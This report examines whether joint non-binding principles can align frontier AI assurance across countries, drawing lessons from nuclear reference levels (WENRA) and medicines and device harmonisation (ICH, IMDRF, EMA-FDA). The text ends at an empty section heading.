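# Whether Joint Technical Principles Can Align Frontier AI Assurance Across Countries Before Binding Rules Exist

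## What joint technical principles are and what they could do for frontier AI

Joint principles are technical documents that regulators or government institutes of several countries publish together and that have no legal force of their own. Nuclear and medicines regulators have used them for decades, and government AI institutes have begun to write them too. A recent example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on testing the kind of model that runs a chatbot.

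Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available, usually release one model in many countries. Each government must decide, under whatever law it has, whether the developer's assurance is good enough. Assurance means the evidence, tests and independent checks that justify confidence in a safety claim. Countries that ask for different evidence may make a developer repeat the same work, and countries that ask for none leave their public dependent on what other governments require. Much of the appeal of joint principles is that officials can agree on them without waiting for legislation. The principles' effect depends on how much of the text is adopted into enforceable rules.

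### From joint principles to binding rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, has published more than 200 safety standards. They do not bind states, and countries use them in different ways, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The IAEA writes "shall" in its Safety Requirements and "should" in its Safety Guides, but even a "shall" has no legal effect inside a country until that country gives it one.

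A national regulator can take a step in that direction by issuing official guidance, which explains how it reads its own law. In FDA's *Guidances*, the US Food and Drug Administration describes its guidance as recommendations that bind neither the agency nor the public. A company may use another method if it satisfies the law. Companies still have a reason to follow guidance, because they know in advance that the regulator's staff find the method acceptable, while a company that departs from it has to argue its own case. In NRC's *Guidance Development*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that its guides contain no requirements, but that a reactor operator may commit to following one as a condition of its licence, which makes the guide binding on that operator. The NRC's policy is to endorse international standards in these guides where appropriate, so a text from abroad can enter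 the American system through them.

Standards bodies, which are mostly private organisations, write technical standards, and industry experts do much of the drafting. In world trade law, compliance with a standard is voluntary and compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, as ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains. EU law puts some standards in between. Under the EU's AI Act, two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards, and the European Commission reviews them. If the Commission finds that they reflect the law accurately, it submits them for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer who follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the developer complies. This procedure is hard to apply to AI because AI systems behave partly by chance, they depend on their data,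 and testers do not yet have mature methods for evaluating them, according to Bisconti and Galisai's *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

A binding rule is a requirement in law, regulation or licence that an authority can enforce with sanctions. Legislatures make binding rules or give other authorities the power to make them. For American reactors, *Hierarchy of Nuclear Regulatory Requirements* (Lochbaum, 2014) puts acts of Congress, such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, at the top. Below them are the regulations that the NRC writes under those acts, and each reactor has an operating licence with its own technical specifications.

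In British nuclear regulation, non-binding international standards can shape what inspectors expect under binding licence conditions. A licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 obliges the operator to produce an "adequate" safety case. Because that word leaves a great deal open, inspectors judge adequacy with the help of guidance such as *Safety cases*, published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In writing it, ONR took account of the reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA), an agreed list of numbered safety requirements. WENRA in turn drew mainly on the IAEA standards. Writing the substance of a joint document into a country's own rules or official guidance is called transposition. The influence here is loose, since ONR treats the reference levels as a source of potential good practice and an operator can justify doing something else.

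### Three measures of convergence

Convergence is the narrowing of differences between countries in what they require, how they test, or what they decide. Many regulators use the word more narrowly. In its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) applies it to requirements and practices that become more alike, and warns that it does not mean one regulator always accepts another's decisions. A claim that a joint document "worked" could mean that countries now have the same text in their rules, that they accept each other's reviews, or that they reach the same decision on the same product, and one of these can happen without the others.

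Suppose two countries, Arland and Belmark, have copied the same joint guideline for stroke-prevention drugs into their national rules word for word. It requires a one-year trial that counts strokes and serious bleeds. A manufacturer files the same dossier in both countries, showing that its new drug prevented nine strokes and caused four serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients treated. Arland has no other treatment, and its regulator approves the drug. Doctors in Belmark already prescribe an older drug that prevents seven strokes and causes one serious bleed per 1,000 patients. Belmark's regulator considers a serious bleed about as bad as a stroke. By that measure, the new drug has a net benefit of five and the older one six, so Belmark refuses approval.

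Both regulators followed the guideline, which specified what the company had to measure but not how much benefit was enough or what to compare it with. Belmark might have accepted Arland's review of the trial without repeating any calculations and still refused approval. Their different decisions don't show that either regulator made a mistake. WHO's (2021) guidance on reliance lists ordinary reasons why one country's assessment may not apply in another, such as a different patient population, other medicines that patients take at the same time, and a climate in which the product keeps less well.

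Countries can also agree on decisions without agreeing on text. Mutual recognition lets economies keep their own regulatory settings, as APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, points out, although it may work only where those settings are already close. The number of countries that have adopted a joint document is therefore evidence only of agreement on text. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 paper by Howell and Ifayemi for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws part of this distinction. It separates policy interoperability, meaning how well the provisions of two frameworks match, from institutional interoperability, meaning how well the work of two institutions matches, which can allow each to recognise the other's functions. It has no separate term for reaching the same verdict on the same model.

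### Reliance, mutual recognition and drift

Regulators can accept another country's review to different degrees. Under reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's review as evidence but makes its own decision and remains accountable for it. Singapore's health regulator, one of IMDRF's examples, runs a shortened review for medical devices that a regulator on its recognised list has already approved. The manufacturer sends proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file. The Singaporean regulator can ask for more and makes the final decision. Regulators can also share the work from the start. For example, one can review the manufacturing data while another reviews the trials.

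Mutual recognition goes further, with regulators formally agreeing to accept each other's results in place of their own. It usually needs binding legal provisions, and WHO notes that such agreements take considerable time and resources because each side must first examine the other's system and find it equivalent. Recognition can also run one way, when a country accepts foreign decisions without requiring anything in return. According to APEC, governments recognise laboratory results and conformity checks more often than whole bodies of law. This is relevant to AI because the joint work so far concerns tests.

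Every form of acceptance depends on what WHO calls sameness of product. The regulator has to confirm that the product is essentially the same one the other regulator reviewed, including its ingredients and manufacturing process. The product can also stop being the same after approval, if one country accepts a change that another has not.

Regulatory drift occurs when national rules or practices diverge after countries have aligned them. Some drift is deliberate and sensible. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* accepts differences that follow from consumer preferences or local conditions, but distinguishes them from differences that arise only because regulators work in isolation. Companies bear costs from both kinds, because they have to find out what each country requires, adapt their production, and prove conformity to each administration separately.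 Preventing drift also has drawbacks. The OECD lists the resources that cooperation uses, shared rules that differ from those a country would have chosen alone, and a real or perceived loss of sovereignty.

### What nuclear and medicines regulators review

A nuclear regulator reviews a safety case, which ONR defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The operator writes and owns the case, which sets out claims about safety, the arguments for them, and the evidence. To support those claims, the operator searches systematically for what could go wrong, from equipment faults to external hazards, and estimates how likely each event is and how bad its consequences would be. The operator uses this analysis to set the limits within which staff must run the plant. ONR also expects the operator to set out the weak points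 and uncertainties of its own argument. The case consists largely of claims and intentions at the design stage, but needs full evidence by the time the plant operates.

Safety cases can become paperwork that operators produce mainly to satisfy the regulator. In 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides with a single one after a government review called for a fundamental reset. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that it wants safety cases to go back to being documents that staff use to run a plant safely.

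A medicines regulator reviews a dossier that covers the product's quality (what it contains, how the company makes it and how long it keeps), non-clinical studies in laboratories and animals, and clinical trials in people. The regulator weighs benefit against risk for the patients who would take the drug, and inspectors may visit the factory. Unlike a safety case, which argues that the operator has controlled the hazards of one plant, a dossier supports a judgement about a product that a company may sell in identical form in dozens of countries.

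### What frontier AI assurance consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run most of the evaluations of their own models. A developer might give a model a set of hacking tasks on an isolated computer and count how many it completes. The score depends heavily on capability elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance before measuring it. A tester who gives the model tools and ten attempts per task will often report a higher score than one who gives the same model a single attempt at the same tasks without tools. Two countries could therefore use the same test questions and get different results.

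Government institutes also test models. In the United States this falls to CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, which is developing methods to measure the capabilities and risks of leading models. Testing a model does not by itself give an institute the power to stop its release. In outside audits, an independent organisation checks a developer's records and practices. These audits depend on documentation, and Howell and Ifayemi argue that making it consistent across countries would support an international auditing profession. They found few conflicts over documentation in the eight policy frameworks they compared, mainly because the frameworks contained little detail about it. They expected conflicts to arise as governments filled in the details and warned against settling on the lowest common denominator.

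Some people propose combining all this in an AI safety case, in which the developer would argue from tests, audits and safeguards that a given model is safe enough for a given use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power. The evidence for AI is weaker, because nobody can yet derive a frontier model's behaviour from its design the way engineers can often calculate how a pump will fail.

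Weak measurements limit what joint principles can do for AI, and NIST still calls AI measurement science an emerging field. The OECD considers cooperation most necessary in several kinds of field, including those that rest on settled science and gain from shared methods, such as chemical testing. Under its system for the mutual acceptance of chemical safety data, one country's tests count in another, and the OECD estimates that reduced testing and harmonised tools save more than €309 million a year. Governments would like something similar for AI. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU declared their intent to work towards "complementarity and interoperability in our technical methodologies", but they did not promise to accept each other's results.

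### The question, and the limits of the comparison

The EU and some US states have binding rules for frontier AI, but many other countries have none. The question is what joint principles can achieve in three situations: where no legislature has acted, where two laws require different evidence, and where a law requires something as general as "adequate" testing and officials must decide what that means. In each situation, their effects on text, acceptance of reviews and decisions may differ.

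This report compares frontier AI with nuclear power and medicines because regulators in both fields wrote shared, non-binding technical documents, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Using both is also helpful because a reactor is regulated by the one country it stands in, while the same medicine is regulated by many countries at once, as a frontier model is.

Both fields, however, had licensing powers before they harmonised. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act by 1954, and British operators needed a licence under the 1965 Act long before WENRA drew up its reference levels. In medicines, the US, European and Japanese authorities and their industry associations founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), then called a conference, in 1990, according to *ICH*, a page by the German medicines regulator BfArM. Companies already had to obtain a marketing authorisation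 in each of the three markets, and ICH was started because of the burden of meeting different requirements, according to EUPATI's patient course *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. The shared guidelines changed the contents of a dossier that companies had to file anyway, and companies could save money by helping to write them.

A country without a frontier AI law requires no such dossier. Developers can ignore a joint testing method published there, and they have little commercial reason to want a common method until at least two governments require evidence. The nuclear and pharmaceutical records are therefore better evidence of how joint principles can connect and support binding rules than of what they can do before such rules exist.

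## How regulators write a joint document: three papers on AI in nuclear plants and medicine

Since 2021, regulators of nuclear power, medicines and medical devices have published joint principles on AI. The drafting dates are on record, and national guidance following these papers is still coming out.

The oldest of the three papers is *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), by the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and American counterparts, the ONR and NRC, published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* in 2026.

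All three papers concern companies' use of AI in products or activities that are already regulated, such as software that reads scans, a tool that analyses maintenance data at a power station, or a model that processes trial results. They do not govern frontier models and don't require anything of a developer that releases a general-purpose chatbot. They are useful here as examples of how officials from different legal systems write about AI together and what their agencies then do with the text.

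### Who wrote the papers and how long they took

The device paper grew out of an FDA action plan for medical software that uses machine learning. Stakeholders had called on the FDA to encourage harmonised good practice, according to *FDA Issues Good Machine Learning Practice Guiding Principles*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The three regulators published the ten principles on 27 October 2021 in a two-page text that names no individual authors.

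The three nuclear regulators formed an informal relationship in March 2022 to discuss new technologies, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. They organised a working group that November, according to Churchill (2024) in *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Canada sent a policy officer, Britain a nuclear inspector and the US a data scientist. A second British official joined them as a principal author, and the four thanked 27 colleagues, including legal staff. The agencies released the paper simultaneously on 5 September 2024, 22 months after the working group began.

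According to EMA, its joint work with the FDA started from a bilateral meeting between the FDA and the EU in April 2024. The two agencies published their ten principles in January 2026. McMullen (2026), who directs the FDA's China office, mentions only "several months of collaboration", so the drafting probably took much less than the 21 months between the meeting and the publication. EMA (2026) told industry associations that a drafting group of 15 people from the EU's network of medicines regulators worked on the text.

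The 2026 drug paper reuses language from the 2021 device paper. Both express the hope that the principles will "help cultivate future growth in this rapidly progressing field", and their closing paragraphs are nearly the same. The drug paper does not cite the device paper, but the FDA worked on both. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, also noticed the resemblance. Reusing sentences that an agency's lawyers and managers have already cleared is one way to reach agreement quickly.

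None of the papers has legal force. The nuclear regulators tell readers not to treat their paper as requirements or even guidance, and state that any future guidance or rules would go through each agency's usual process. The paper therefore has less standing than the non-binding guidance that NRC and ONR ordinarily issue. Lawyers at McGuireWoods describe the drug principles as "not formal industry guidance" but expect them to foreshadow it. FDA, Health Canada and MHRA write that their device principles can "inform" good practice. The British government's website files those principles under "Guidance", so readers in different countries may think the same two pages have a different standing.

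### What the papers contain

The device principles cover a product from design to use. Manufacturers should involve clinical and technical experts throughout and collect data that represent the patients the device is for. They should keep test data separate from training data, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen. They should measure how well the device and any clinician who works with it perform together. After release, they should monitor the device and control the risks of retraining the model, such as losing accuracy on some group of patients.

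The EMA and FDA principles cover AI that produces or analyses evidence about a medicine, from laboratory studies through clinical trials to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. A company should define the "context of use", meaning the AI's role and the reason for using it, record where its data came from and how it processed them, and re-evaluate the system on a schedule. Each principle is only one or two sentences long, and some would exclude very little, such as the principle that AI should "align with ethical and human-centric values".

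The nuclear paper runs to 24 pages and contains more engineering. It starts from the principle that a designer should use the simplest technology that does the job, and it acknowledges that AI will sometimes be the wrong choice. It also states that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Its solution is to build safety into the surrounding system. If a conventional device limits the AI's outputs to a safe range, a wrong output does no harm. Other independent safeguards can also back up the AI, so that the plant never relies on it alone.

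The regulators apply the same reasoning to staff. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but nobody can do this with most modern AI systems. Operators may therefore distrust a sound system, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it. No specific standard exists for AI in control rooms, so the regulators suggest that a company wanting to use it there carry out a gap analysis. The company lists the existing standards on control rooms and software, identifies where the AI falls outside them, and finds another way to manage the remaining risk. An annex lists dozens of standards to start from.

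### One topic side by side: grading risk

All three papers include the idea that riskier uses of AI need more care, or at least that developers should manage risk methodically, but some develop it much further than others. The nuclear regulators drew a chart whose two axes are the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. An AI that helps engineers design a safety system could have serious consequences, but people have time to check its output. An AI that directly adjusts a reactor's protection system may act before anyone can check.

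| Paper | Consequence of failure | Autonomy | What greater risk leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Two levels: minimal or no effect on safety and security, or a potentially significant one | Two levels: AI supports a human decision, or AI decides with supervision or little human intervention | Potentially more scrutiny; where people cannot check in time, the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must compensate |
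| EMA and FDA | "Model risk", without levels | No levels; assessments include how people and AI interact | Validation, mitigation and oversight in proportion to the risk |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA | No levels; "methodical risk management" | No levels; tests focus on the human-AI team where a person is involved | Nothing specific |

Even with the nuclear chart, countries would not classify every system the same way. One example in the paper is an AI that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. A turbine is not a safety system, so a failure seems to matter little. But poorer maintenance could make the turbine trip more often, each trip could shut down the reactor, and repeated shutdowns would place unnecessary demands on the reactor's protection systems. One regulator might grade this tool by its direct effect and another by the whole chain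 of events. The paper presents the chart as one way of thinking about risk and does not try to quantify it.

### Thresholds, test methods and acceptance criteria

None of the three papers specifies which test an AI system must take or what score it must reach. The device regulators ask for a sample "of adequate size" and "statistically sound" test plans. EMA and the FDA ask for "appropriately designed" testing. The nuclear regulators point to existing standards for software that performs safety functions, but they add that nuclear standards were not written with AI in mind.

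The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing contain much of the missing detail. *Annex 22* would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. According to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, EMA's inspectors developed it with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for pharmaceutical inspectors, and the European Commission opened a consultation in July 2025. The annex applies to critical uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

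Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces. If human inspectors now catch 97% of cracked vials, the AI must catch at least 97%. This threshold is concrete but varies from factory to factory, and a company that has never measured its inspectors' performance would have to do so first.

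The same draft attaches detailed requirements to the phrase "independent test data". When a company splits one pool of data into training and test sets, the staff who train the model must never have had access to the test set. The company must record who opens the test data, and when and how many times it uses them. If the company is too small to separate its staff in this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

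Precise wording also attracts objections. The draft annex would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical uses because they can give different outputs for the same input. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, wanted the annex to set expectations for such models instead of excluding them. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments and, according to EMA, suggested some support for allowing generative AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency held an expert workshop on the annex in the summer of 2026 and is reassessing the exclusion. In February 2026 EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June it had moved the date to early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026).

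### What the regulators issued afterwards

A later document may resemble a joint paper without having been influenced by it. Both might recommend separating test data from training data, for example, because that is ordinary practice in machine learning. Publication order alone is therefore very weak evidence of influence. The evidence is good when the later document cites the joint paper or copies its wording, or when the agency that issued the later document states the connection.

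The device principles have the clearest record of later use. The 2021 document named IMDRF, the forum of medical device regulators, as a body that could take the work further. In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, the same three regulators, published *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), which opens with the 2021 principles. In January 2025, IMDRF issued its own ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) calls them "practically identical" to the 2021 list. IMDRF's reference list contains only its own publications, so a search for citations would miss the connection, but the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* explains that the forum's document builds on the earlier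 one.

The changes are small but add some detail on risk. IMDRF's members now expect the extent of outside validation to be proportionate to risk, and they list a device's level of autonomy as a consideration in testing. They also note that a device may contain a foundation model, a large general-purpose model built by someone other than the manufacturer.

IMDRF then drafted its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which has an appendix linking each of the ten principles to stages in a device's life. One risk it lists is that a device gets worse because another company has changed the general-purpose model inside it. This is the closest any of these documents comes to frontier AI, and the device manufacturer is responsible for managing the risk. IMDRF also warns that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance and "does not imply a convergence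 of regulations across jurisdictions". Over more than four years, a two-page text by three regulators became the shared text of an international forum, which also drafted a detailed companion to it.

For medicines, much of the detailed work came before the joint paper. EMA released a draft of its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) in July 2023, and the FDA released a draft of its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) in January 2025. The FDA's draft proposes seven steps for judging whether an AI model's output is credible for a particular context of use, based on the model's risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The terms "context of use" and "model risk" reappear in the joint principles a year later. Any influence probably ran from the FDA's draft to the joint paper, but the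 shared vocabulary is only circumstantial evidence, and the joint paper cites neither agency's earlier document. The draft manufacturing annex also predates the joint paper and cites none of the joint papers.

EMA plans to supplement the principles with EU guidance. It is preparing documents on AI in clinical development and in the monitoring of side effects, and the second should go to public consultation in 2027. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require EMA to write AI guidance for the whole life of a medicine. Until those texts appear, nobody can tell how much of the joint paper they will include.

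In October 2024, the NRC published a review of whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It found them generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. The joint paper had come out a month earlier, but it cannot have prompted the review, which began in June 2023. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a paper about natural language processing, which it describes as building on the principles it wrote with Canada and the UK. That paper is about how regulators themselves can use AI, for instance to sort written reports of events at power stations. It may spread the principles to two more countries without changing what any of these countries requires of plant operators.

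Churchill reported in December 2024 that ONR's plans for AI included guidance, and that the three regulators were considering a second joint paper on combinations such as AI with robotics or remote operation. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has since brought together regulators, plant operators and technologists to work through a mock safety case for an AI that detects anomalies in plant data. The participants recommended that a group write technical guidance on validation, uncertainty and explainability, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The 2024 paper offers considerations on these subjects but no test.

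### Why general wording agrees easily and diverges later

General wording suits joint drafting because each agency can sign it without changing its law or existing guidance. The EMA and the FDA could both endorse validation in proportion to risk while working under different statutes, and neither had to accept the other's view of how much validation a given risk requires. The nuclear regulators wrote that they would harmonise their approaches as far as practicable, but that if one of them accepted an AI system, the others might want to assess it themselves. They kept that reservation even though they cooperate on reviewing reactor designs.

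When drafters leave their differences out of a joint text, regulators can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a company uses scans from ten hospitals to train a device to find lung tumours. One regulator accepts a test on new patients from the same hospitals, with a written explanation of why the overlap does not matter, and the device finds 94 of 100 tumours. Another regulator requires scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the device finds only 85 of 100, because it had partly learned the peculiarities of the first ten hospitals' scanners. Under the 2021 principles, training and test data should be "appropriately independent", and developers should address factors such as the patient and the site. Both regulators can say that they followed these principles. IMDRF's later wording would not settle the matter either, because it links external validation to risk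 without giving a scale for risk.

Regulators have a reasonable case for staying general. At the February 2026 meeting with industry, associations asked for templates, checklists and examples. European officials replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context and companies remain responsible for their own practices. The manufacturing annex supports their position to some extent, since EMA began to reconsider the annex's exclusion of generative AI within a year of proposing it. A general sentence about proportionate validation would not have needed revisiting, but it would have given manufacturers less guidance.

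Writing regional guidance first makes divergence more likely. In June 2026, European officials noted emerging proposals for AI guidance from ICH, the body behind the shared drug guidelines, but decided that European guidance remained their first priority. The FDA is meanwhile seeking comments on its own approach to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. If each region settles its details alone, international negotiators will have to reconcile finished texts that companies have already built their procedures around.

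EMA and the FDA now have different official names for the subject of their joint principles, less than a year after publishing them. The two agencies have been preparing a joint glossary of about 50 AI terms, due in the last quarter of 2026. In November 2026 the FDA began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under a presidential order that covers federal agencies (FDA, 2026). The change extends to policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The practical harm may be slight, because the FDA uses the new term for the same technology. But the decision came from outside the group of officials who had agreed on the principles.

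## How European nuclear regulators turned a voluntary list into national rules

The AI papers described above leave each agency free to decide what to do with the text. European nuclear regulators, by contrast, promised to write their list of reference levels into national rules by a fixed date. They let other countries check their claims and now publish their progress every year.

The heads of western Europe's nuclear regulators founded WENRA in 1999. The association cannot make law. Its aims included developing a common approach to nuclear safety and giving EU institutions an independent view of safety in countries applying to join. Nine countries tested the method in a pilot study between 2000 and 2002. WENRA then admitted the regulators of seven central and eastern European countries, and 17 countries took part in the main study (WENRA 2006). When the regulators revised the list in 2014,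 the 17 members had a total of 136 power reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

### How the regulators drew up the list

The regulators divided the subject into 18 issues, such as staff training, fire protection and severe accident management. They chose issues on which they expected countries to differ, so the list did not fully describe a safe reactor. One country wrote the first draft for each issue. Its experts picked out the most important sentences in the IAEA's Safety Requirements and added key recommendations from the IAEA's Safety Guides. They wrote all of them with "shall", where the IAEA's guides use "should", so some recommendations became stricter on WENRA's list. On this list, "shall" meant only that every country had to compare its own rules with the sentence and deal with any difference.

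Countries could also propose additions from their own rules. An addition had to apply to existing reactors and demand more than the IAEA standards did, and the group had to accept it by consensus or majority vote. Very few were accepted. WENRA attributes this to the rising level of the IAEA standards, which many of its members had worked on in IAEA committees. The regulators therefore started from a text they already knew and largely agreed with. Officials writing joint documents about a new technology don't have that advantage.

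Most levels state a goal and leave the engineering open. One on the 2014 list, which WENRA (2023) reproduces, reads in full: "The threats due to combustible gases shall be managed." A few are more exact. WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) mentions one on natural hazards, under which the events that a plant's design must allow for should have a yearly probability of no more than 1 in 10,000, and the design must assume an earthquake ground acceleration of at least a tenth of gravity.

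### How countries scored themselves and each other

Each country assessed whether a national requirement covered the substance of each level and whether all its operating plants had put that level into practice. On each question it gave itself an A for yes, a B for a difference it could justify on safety grounds, or a C for a gap it had to close. It could claim a B, for instance, for an old plant whose owner had already decided to shut it down.

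On the legal question, WENRA accepted laws and regulations, as well as non-binding guidance that a regulator had formally published. It did not accept a company's own documents or a decision addressed to a single company. It also rejected voluntary agreements with industry, because nobody could guarantee they would survive a change in a company's organisation or finances.

The countries then split into two groups to question each other's scores. They examined the evidence and asked for more where it was thin, and a C applied until the country supplied it. At first the groups looked for broad similarity between a level and the national rule, but they found this hard to do consistently over 18 months of meetings. They switched to a stricter test, whether the national rule contained the level's key words, and all the countries rescored their earlier answers. This produced more Cs. A C could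 now mean that a whole level was missing or only one key word, and WENRA warned readers not to use the scores to compare the safety of plants in different countries.

The 17 countries gave nearly 5,000 answers to each question. For national rules, 55% were A, 4% B and 41% C. For the plants, 88% were A, 6% B and 6% C. The two sets of answers differed especially widely on safety policy, where only about 30% of the answers showed a formal national requirement. Plants in every country already did almost everything on the list, although some did not pass the policy on to subcontractors. Only two countries formally required operators to have long-term staffing plans.

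The study did not cover how strictly regulators enforced their rules or what evidence they accepted in a safety case, so it did not compare their decisions.

### The 2010 deadline and Belgium's new decree

In December 2005, the heads of the regulators signed a statement in Stockholm committing to improve and harmonise their regulatory systems by 2010, with the reference levels as a minimum. Each country published an action plan to close its gaps, and WENRA checked progress every year.

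In Belgium, for example, nuclear regulations dealt mainly with radiation protection. A safety report set out each plant's safety requirements, and the licence obliged the operator to follow it. Because these reports were neither public nor general rules, WENRA counted only a minority of its reference levels as part of Belgian law. In 2007 the regulator, FANC, started a project to write a new regulation. No existing Belgian rule dealt with reactor safety, so the drafters gave the new text the same structure as the reference levels.

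FANC sent the first part to the operator for comment at the end of 2008 and the second in mid-2009. The draft went to a scientific council in early 2010 and to other advisory bodies and the European Commission that July. The King signed the decree on 30 November 2011, almost a year after the deadline. The drafters had also extended some of the levels to other nuclear facilities, such as research reactors, because Belgium had no comparable rules for them either.

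Belgium also had 35 gaps in the plants themselves. The operator proposed a plan for closing them, and a committee of senior staff from the operator and the regulator reviewed each action. By the end of 2010 the regulator had signed off 15 of them, according to WENRA (2011). The operator expected the most laborious actions, on fire protection and on calculating the probability of accidents, to take until the end of 2015.

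Of the WENRA cases, this comes closest to a joint text filling a gap in national law, although FANC already supervised the companies it was writing rules for.

Other countries had older rules to replace. The Czech regulator found that its legislation was inconsistent with 172 of 288 levels. It planned to amend a decree and issue new safety guides, which it would publish in the official journal to raise their legal status. Germany's rules dated from the 1970s and 1980s and had 90 gaps. The federal environment ministry put a new draft online in April 2009 and tested it with five federal states until mid-2011, because it wanted the federation and the states to adopt the rules unanimously. German plants had 28 gaps and closed all but two while the new rules were still in draft.

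WENRA reported progress in every country, though several had missed the deadline. Sweden blamed circumstances such as the merger of its two nuclear authorities. The work took far more time and staff than the regulators had expected, and in many countries they could not finish it alone. A regulator can usually publish guidance on its own authority, but a decree or an act needs approval from a government or a parliament, and ministers had not signed the pledge and were not bound by it.

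### The revision after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. EU countries then carried out "stress tests", which reassessed how their plants would cope with extreme natural events and the loss of power or cooling. The group that ran the tests asked WENRA to write new levels, and in September 2014 WENRA published a revised list of 342 levels, of which 101 were new or changed. The list had a new section on natural hazards and a longer one on "design extension", which means preparing a plant for accidents worse than those its designers had assumed. In October 2014 the members promised to bring their national rules into line by a target date of 2017.

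The new peer review covered the 101 levels and assessed each country's position at the end of October 2015. Reviewers read the national reports in advance, sent written questions, and discussed the answers in three groups during 2016. Countries that claimed to have little left to do faced the most questions. Spain, which ended the review with six gaps, received 198 questions and comments, and Finland, with 11 gaps, received 183. Bulgaria, which acknowledged gaps at almost every level, received 11. The questions often lowered a country's score, but usually only slightly.

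The share of countries that met a given level ranged from 13% to 87%. The lowest figure, two countries out of 15, applied to levels on accidents that affect a reactor and its spent fuel store together, accidents that affect several installations at one site, and protection against natural hazards. These were among the main lessons of Fukushima, so the rules that regulators most wanted to change were the furthest behind. Bulgaria's low score was mostly due to timing. It had 100 gaps at the end of October 2015, but its new regulation on plant safety came into force a year later, while the review was finishing.

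The review also revealed disagreements that the wording had hidden. Some levels require operators to make improvements in a "timely" way, which several countries found hard to put into a regulation because the word sets no deadline. The group concluded that regulators usually secure timeliness through enforcement. Some countries had only a general rule that safety margins must be sufficient, with no specific rule for natural hazards, and the group accepted that. The regulators behind the joint AI papers have not had to defend their wording to one another in this way.

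### Why the UK could not be scored

Most WENRA countries write the levels into their own regulations or guidance. In the UK, ONR instead names the whole WENRA list as relevant good practice in one of the assessment guides for its inspectors, and states that it expects operators to follow the list. British law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and an operator begins to show that it has done so by following relevant good practice. In its current guide on safety cases, ONR is less firm and describes the levels only as a source of potential good practice. ONR argued that the single reference was enough, since it can take enforcement action against an operator that falls short of good practice.

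The other regulators could not score the UK level by level, because ONR had not submitted a level-by-level comparison. Some also objected to the method itself, pointing out that other ONR guides still cited older versions of the levels and arguing that a regulator comes to understand the levels better by working them into its own rules. ONR replied that its inspectors do this work later, when they assess an operator's safety case. It added a warning to the guides with outdated references and promised to update them by the end of 2017. The group accepted that the UK considers the levels implemented, and left the country out of the percentages.

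Adoption by reference is fast, and ONR could do it without Parliament. But it gives other countries little to check, because one sentence in a guide does not show how British inspectors apply each of several hundred levels.

### Progress since 2018

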